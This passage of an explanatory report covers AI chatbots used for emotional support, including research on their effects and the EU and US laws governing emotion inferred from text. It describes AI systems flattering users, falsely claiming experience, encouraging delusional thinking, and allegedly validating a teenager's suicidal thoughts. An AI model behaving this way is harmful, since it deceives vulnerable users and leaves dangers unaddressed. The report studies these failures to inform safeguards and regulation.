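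A likely reason is that the flattering replies included less about the other person in the conflict and their point of view. Users didn't necessarily notice this. They often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Some of the users Volpato and colleagues interviewed also thought AI was objective, partly because it isn't human.

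The experiments don't show that sympathy itself does this damage. The researchers varied whether the chatbot endorsed the user's actions ("You were right to ignore her calls"), not whether it accepted the user's feelings ("Anyone would be hurt by that"). In the imagined disputes, they separately varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore keep a warm tone and still have the chatbot question what the user did.

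The comparison also exaggerates the harm if the critical replies were too harsh. The study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Forum users had voted on the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, so being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a mistake for them. The ratings also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they later did.

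People seem ready to act on a chatbot's advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed an AI's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions that were hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their wellbeing.

Companies can make flattery worse by training models on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. Cao and colleagues quote the company's admission that the model had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer who treats high ratings as proof of a good reply could make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

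### Missing danger

A chatbot can recognise distress and still respond to it dangerously. One participant in *Generative Confidants* had cut off contact with an abusive relative and feared the relative would come to their home. The AI replied that it had "seen many other people" in this situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them. It had recognised the user's fear, but it had no such experience, and the user might have needed a safety plan.

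Delusions pose a similar problem. If someone writes that the neighbours are listening through the walls, "that sounds frightening" is probably an accurate reading of how they feel. Adding that it makes sense to stay awake and keep watch would endorse the belief. Validating people usually makes them feel understood, but the habit can lead a model from the first reply to the second.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Chancellor and colleagues (2025) tested language models, including GPT-4o, against standards for good therapy. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some critical conditions. For example, they encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute mainly to sycophancy. Larger and newer models did so too. Amat-Lefort and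 colleagues name schizophrenia and alcohol dependence as conditions that models stigmatised.

In a broader comparison of 38 major models, McCoy and others found that GPT-4o affirmed claims suggesting possible psychosis 68% of the time, according to Cao and colleagues. But GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither study gives a good estimate of how often assistants in use in late 2026 would fail. The studies are still useful as tests that developers can repeat on each new model, using messages where the kind reply and the safe reply differ.

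Stigma also matters for trust because most users may not notice it. Someone with mild stress may have months of helpful conversations with an app and recommend it to a friend with schizophrenia. Their experience is evidence that the app can help with mild stress, but it doesn't show how the app would respond to someone with schizophrenia.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Cheng and colleagues cite a news report of the case as an example of the harms linked to sycophantic AI. The allegations describe a serious form of overtrust, in which a person turns to a system that seems to understand them instead of to people who could intervene. But a lawsuit can't show how often this happens or what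 would have happened without the chatbot.

### Dependence

Someone can also come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false about it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured emotional dependence by how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

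They randomly assigned each person a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic. Some people chose their own topics, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others got impersonal ones. These are some of the resulting coefficients, where a negative number means less loneliness or dependence at the end:

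| Assigned condition | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

The engaging voice and the personal topics were both associated with less dependence, which suggests that emotional conversation doesn't by itself make people dependent. The personal topics were also associated with more loneliness. All these effects were small, and talking about gratitude is different from confiding in a chatbot during a crisis.

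Even these results are less clear than random assignment would normally make them, because the analysis compared people who had spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, and the assigned voice affected that time. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 minutes for text. If the engaging voice makes people talk more, and talking more makes them dependent, then comparing people with equal use hides that part of the voice's effect. Giving someone the engaging voice could therefore be riskier than the −0.11 implies.

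Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, and their use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day. Those who spent longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Heavy use could have caused this, but people who were becoming lonelier during the month may also have talked to the chatbot more as a result. The same uncertainty applies to an exploratory finding that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

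Across all the conditions, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Because everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as holidays or the time of year, caused these changes. Average dependence was low near the start, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so we can learn little from the study about people who are already strongly attached to a companion app.

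### Benefits in supervised trials

People may still have good reasons to use chatbots for support. In *Generative Confidants*, 22 of the 24 participants described feeling better during or after conversations. In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' seven-country survey, users gave high ratings to AI's constant availability (4.26 out of 5), low cost (4.12) and the freedom to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.10).

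Trials of mental health chatbots provide better evidence, but most participants had safeguards that ordinary users lack. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to join a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among those who used Therabot. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. The comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of receiving attention and expecting to improve.

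*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) reports a smaller study by the company Spring Health, in which 125 adults with at least mild symptoms used its chatbot for two weeks. Their average depression score fell from 10.1 to 8.8 on a 24-point scale, and anxiety fell by a similar amount. The study had no control group, and extreme scores tend to drift back towards the middle, as PAIR's mood ratings may have done. This drift could explain both the overall improvement and why those who started with the worst symptoms seemed to improve most.

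Of the 3,406 people who answered the screening questions, only 184 qualified. The study excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, anyone with a serious mental illness and anyone already in therapy. It also excluded many people for more ordinary reasons, such as living in an ineligible state. Software checked the conversations for signs of danger and alerted clinicians, who reviewed every alert within two hours.

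This study also compared users' first impressions with how much they improved. People who felt that the chatbot understood their concerns tended to improve more, though the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.22). Neither trusting the chatbot nor feeling heard correlated significantly with improvement. The study had so few people that it could have missed weak correlations, but its results give developers no reason to treat trust as a sign that an app is helping.

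A British programme reduced the risks by limiting what its chatbot could write. *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety* (Papiernik, Dzula et al., 2025) describes a course of up to nine weeks that 299 people with anxiety used. The chatbot interpreted their messages but could answer only with text that clinicians had written in advance. Human coordinators supported the users. A clinician first assessed each applicant and excluded anyone at significant risk of harm or with a condition such as psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

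In a matched but non-randomised comparison, chatbot users' anxiety fell about as much as it does in therapy with a person. But users got frustrated when the chatbot misunderstood them, and they wanted a more personal experience. A freer, more perceptive chatbot would probably have pleased them more, but its developers could no longer have checked every reply beforehand.

These results therefore apply to a chatbot used with screening and supervision. A person who reads that "AI therapy works" and turns to a general assistant gets neither. The trials also excluded the people for whom a missed danger would matter most.

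### Safeguards

A good safeguard doesn't simply make people trust an AI less. It makes them rely on it less where it is weak, while leaving them free to benefit where it is strong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice, and developers try two warnings, with these invented results:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 70 |
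| General warning | 60 | 50 |
| Warning about specific weaknesses | 78 | 35 |

The general warning prevents 20 bad decisions and 20 good ones, while the specific warning prevents 35 bad decisions and only two good ones. The general warning might still look better in a survey of trust, because it makes people more cautious about everything, even though it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

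The simplest safeguard is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Cheng and colleagues tested this by showing AI-written replies to another 801 people, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. The AI label reduced trust, lowering ratings of the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points and of its capability by 0.56. But it made no significant difference to the effects of flattery, which still made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small protective effect, but other research has also found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

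A label identifies the system but not what it does badly. A more specific statement, such as "I can't judge whether this symptom is urgent", might work better because it arrives when the user needs it and suggests what to do instead. The result for labels is a good reason to test such statements by what people do next, not by whether they remember the warning. Even a warning that lowers trust might not change how much some people use AI. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, trust had no significant link with how often people used AI among those over 45 or those without a college degree. Their use was linked to its perceived benefits.

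Changing the advice had a much clearer effect than changing the label. In the live chats, users were more willing to repair the conflict after talking to the chatbot that disapproved of their actions than after talking to the flattering one. But they rated the disapproving chatbot's replies 0.46 points lower and were less inclined to return to it. A company that chose between the two by ratings would keep the flattering one. Developers who want to keep the better advice have to measure something else, such as whether users can describe the other person's point of view afterwards.

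Inviting users to correct the AI addresses a different problem. PAIR's invitations led to calmer descriptions for at least one user, but the study had no group without them, so it can't show how they affected trust. They might even increase overtrust. Participants in *Generative Confidants* trusted AI more after learning to shape its replies, but a user who corrects "sad" to "frightened" improves only the AI's reading of their emotion, and the medical advice that follows may be no better.

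Handing a conversation to a person is the most direct protection against a missed danger. In the Spring Health study, 10 of the 125 participants set off an alert. Clinicians read the flagged conversations and decided that none required a phone call. This shows that the alert system could run for two weeks without overwhelming the staff, but not whether a call would have helped. It also doesn't show whether the software missed anyone, because the clinicians reviewed only flagged conversations.

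The same arrangement would be hard to provide for a popular app. If 8% of a million users set off an alert every two weeks, clinicians would have to read about 5,700 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 950 hours, or about 120 people working eight-hour shifts. A general app would probably have a lower rate, since Spring Health recruited people with symptoms and deliberately made its software oversensitive.

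## Which laws cover emotion inferred from text?

The EU's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, so they don't cover emotion inferred from typed words alone, but other laws often do. In both the EU and the United States, the rules for a text-based app depend mainly on what its developer claims, what the results reveal about the user and who acts on them.

### The EU's definition

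The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one for working out the "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or heartbeat. Under the Act, unlike under EU data protection law, data can count as biometric even if they couldn't identify the person.

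The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this definition to writing. Analysing the content of a text for emotion doesn't use biometric data, but analysing how someone types (their keystrokes) does. An app could therefore infer sadness from the words "I'm fine, just tired" without being an emotion recognition system, but it would become one if it also inferred emotion from the writer's hesitant typing. An app that lets people dictate entries probably stays outside the definition if it analyses only the transcribed words, not the tone of voice.

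The European Parliament had wanted a broader definition. According to *EU law and emotion data* (2023), Parliament's version included "thoughts" and "states of mind", as well as "biometric-based data". But its examples of such data were facial expressions, movements, pulse and voice, so even this version was mainly about signals from the body.

### The workplace and school ban

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as applying only to systems that use biometric data. The ban's wording doesn't include this condition, but the Commission adds it for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

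On this reading, an employer may not use AI to track a team's mood from voices and faces on video calls, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from analysing their typed messages for mood. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them, so an employer who relies on them takes some legal risk. A worker could argue that lawmakers chose broader words for the ban than the defined term "emotion recognition system", which they used elsewhere in the Act.

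Text analysis at work can also fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that scores employees' messages for frustration and passes the scores to their managers could well qualify as high-risk, whether or not the ban covers it.

### Other duties under the AI Act

The table shows how the main rules apply to an AI system that infers emotion, depending on the signal it uses.

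| Rule | Typed words alone | Voice, face, heartbeat or typing rhythm | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | No, on the Commission's reading | Yes | February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | No | Yes | August 2026 |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | Yes | Yes | August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | No | Yes | December 2027 |

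The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains the two disclosure duties. Organisations that use an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. Companies that provide a chatbot must make sure users know it is AI, unless this is obvious. A text-based journaling app may therefore have to disclose that its replies come from AI, but this part of the Act doesn't require it to disclose that it labels moods.

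The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, delayed parts of the AI Act. The high-risk duties for emotion recognition now start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The delay doesn't affect the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendment also kept the definition of emotion recognition tied to biometric data.

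When the high-risk duties start, two apps that give the same advice could face different rules depending on how they infer emotion. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch that infers sadness from heart rate or voice as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result. They don't specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, although a companion that reads emotion from voice or video calls could be.

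The ban on harmful manipulation applies whatever signal a system uses. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An app that detected despair in a message and falsely told the user that only a paid upgrade could keep them safe might break the first ban. Choosing a gentler tone for someone who seems sad wouldn't, because it involves neither deception nor significant harm.

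### Inferred emotion as health data

A system that the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to a mood label stored in someone's account, whether the label came from their words or their pulse. The company needs a legal basis for using the label, must tell the user the purpose and may use the label only in ways compatible with that purpose.

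Health data have stronger protection under the GDPR, which defines them as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. A company generally can't process them unless the user explicitly consents or another specific exception applies. Emotion isn't a protected category of its own, so "probable depression" would count as health data, but "annoyed about the train" normally wouldn't.

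Many labels fall between these two. A label of "low" on one evening reveals little about someone's health, but eight weeks of "low", combined with entries about poor sleep and used to recommend a programme for depression, probably reveal a good deal. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protected categories include data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the information doesn't have to be correct, so a developer can't avoid the rules by arguing that its depression label is often wrong.

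The entry may contain health data even if the app infers nothing. "Mum's scan is tomorrow" reveals something about the mother's health, and she hasn't agreed to the app using that information.

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, considers an employer who receives a score that rates a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The GDPR gives people some protection from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting the applicant could be such a decision. The employer couldn't avoid this rule by having a manager approve every score without looking at the evidence, because human review has to be meaningful. But the rule wouldn't normally apply to an app that uses a mood label only to suggest a breathing exercise.

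The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that these were separate from the AI Act amendment and still had to go through the legislative process.

### State laws in the United States

Several US states passed laws in 2025 on AI therapy or companion chatbots. Most depend on what a product offers or how it behaves, so they can cover text-based apps. These are some of their main rules, as passed:

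| State | What brings a product under the law | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy | A licensed professional has to provide it, and can't let AI conduct the therapy |
| Nevada | Presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care | Companies can't do this |
| Utah | Offering a chatbot that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | The chatbot has to disclose that it is AI, and the company faces limits on selling users' data |
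| California | Offering a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The company needs a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts |
| New York | Simulating a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal conversation | The company needs a similar procedure and has to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person |

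Illinois also bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, with no exception for text. But the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the same mood label could be lawful in a journaling app but unlawful in a therapist's software.

New York's law expressly includes text in its definition of emotion recognition, unlike the EU's. But the duties in New York's law depend on whether the product acts as a companion. An app that only labels a diary entry probably isn't a companion, while one that remembers the entry and asks the next day how the user feels about it might be.

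Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act protects mental health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, so it could cover a depression label based on ordinary diary entries. California and Colorado have added neural data to their privacy laws, but Horiuchi explains that these additions cover only data from measurements of the nervous system. California's definition expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural data.

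### Medical devices and advertising claims

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, generally treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. Under its wellness policy, the FDA accepts claims about relaxation and managing stress, for example.

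The FDA has also said that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some low-risk software, including apps that help people with diagnosed depression or anxiety practise coping skills. Helping someone practise a skill is different from deciding whether they have depression. A company can't turn a diagnostic tool into a wellness product just by adding a disclaimer, because the FDA can consider the company's advertising and what the software does.

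The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims whether or not a product is a medical device. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, an independent test on general content found the detector 53% accurate. Workado's model had been trained mainly on academic writing. A developer who tests an emotion classifier on Reddit comments and advertises the resulting accuracy for diary entries could have the same problem.

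If a company reports user ratings fairly, they may support a claim such as "most users found our mood labels accurate", but not "our app correctly identifies your emotions", which is a claim about measured accuracy. A claim to detect depression needs even stronger evidence, such as a comparison with clinical diagnoses in people like the app's users.

### One journaling app and four claims

Suppose an app called Lamplight labels the mood of each typed entry and suggests an exercise. Its developer makes increasingly ambitious claims about the app without changing the software.

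| Claim | Likely position in the EU | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Reflect on your day" | The GDPR applies, and users have to know that replies come from AI | Wellness product |
| "Spot patterns and manage stress" | As above, but mood histories are more likely to be health data | Usually still a wellness product |
| "Therapy for your anxiety" | Health data, and probably a medical device | Probably a medical device, and unlawful to offer in Illinois or Nevada without the required professional care |
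| "Detects depression" | Health data and a medical device | Medical device that needs clinical evidence |

The first claim doesn't exempt the app from every law. If someone writes about their antidepressants, Lamplight holds health data, no matter how modest its slogan is. If it starts acting like a companion, the laws in California and New York may also apply.

The third claim changes the developer's legal position most in some US states, because it offers a service that those states reserve for professionals. The developer could hire a licensed therapist, but in Illinois the therapist couldn't simply supervise while the app conducted the sessions.

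The fourth claim could make Lamplight high-risk under the AI Act, even though it uses only typed words. The Act separately classifies AI in products such as medical devices as high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment before sale, and software for diagnosing depression probably would. Horiuchi gives August 2028 as the date when the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products start to apply, but medical device law already applies.

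Lamplight's legal position would also change if an employer bought the app for staff and could see their moods. The information could then affect someone's job, even if the app's slogan were still "reflect on your day".

### Regulating the signal or the use

Rules based on the type of signal are fairly easy to apply, because a regulator can check whether a product records a voice or measures a heartbeat without first deciding what counts as manipulation. Treating bodily signals more strictly also makes sense, because people can't control their heart rate as easily as what they write in a diary, and a device that monitors them all day is harder to avoid than a text box. A rule that covered every inference about someone's mood could also burden harmless software, such as a writing assistant that suggests a friendlier tone.

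The main objection is that companies can get around such a rule by using a different signal. In Horiuchi's example, the employer could get the same instability score from a brain-sensing wearable or from the applicant's writing. If both scores are equally accurate and lead to the same decision, the applicant loses the job either way. The AI Act restricts emotion recognition partly because of its limited reliability and differences between people and cultures. These problems also affect text, where readings match writers' self-reports only loosely.

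Rules based on use address the harm more directly. A law could ban employers from basing hiring decisions on inferred emotion, whatever the source, while leaving people free to track their own moods. It could also cover systems that infer an emotion and act on it immediately without storing a label. But rules that apply only when someone makes a harmful decision may take effect too late. By then, a company may have sold a user's mood history to several others, and the user may not know who has it.

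Horiuchi proposes combining basic rules for any technology that produces a claim about an identifiable person's mental state with stricter duties that depend on the risks. Private mood tracking on a user's own device would have to give the user clear information and an easy way to delete data. Continuous monitoring would need more safeguards, and using the results for decisions about jobs or insurance would need independent review. Using bodily signals could add further duties. The proposal would presumptively ban some combinations, such as secretly inferring someone's mental health and using that inference to reject them for a job.

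The thresholds are untested, and terms such as "substantial disadvantage" would be open to dispute. Still, this approach suits text better than the EU's present definition because it would treat a private diary differently from an employer's scan of staff messages. It also accounts for risks that better accuracy doesn't remove, since an employer who correctly infers an applicant's depression can do as much damage as one who gets it wrong.
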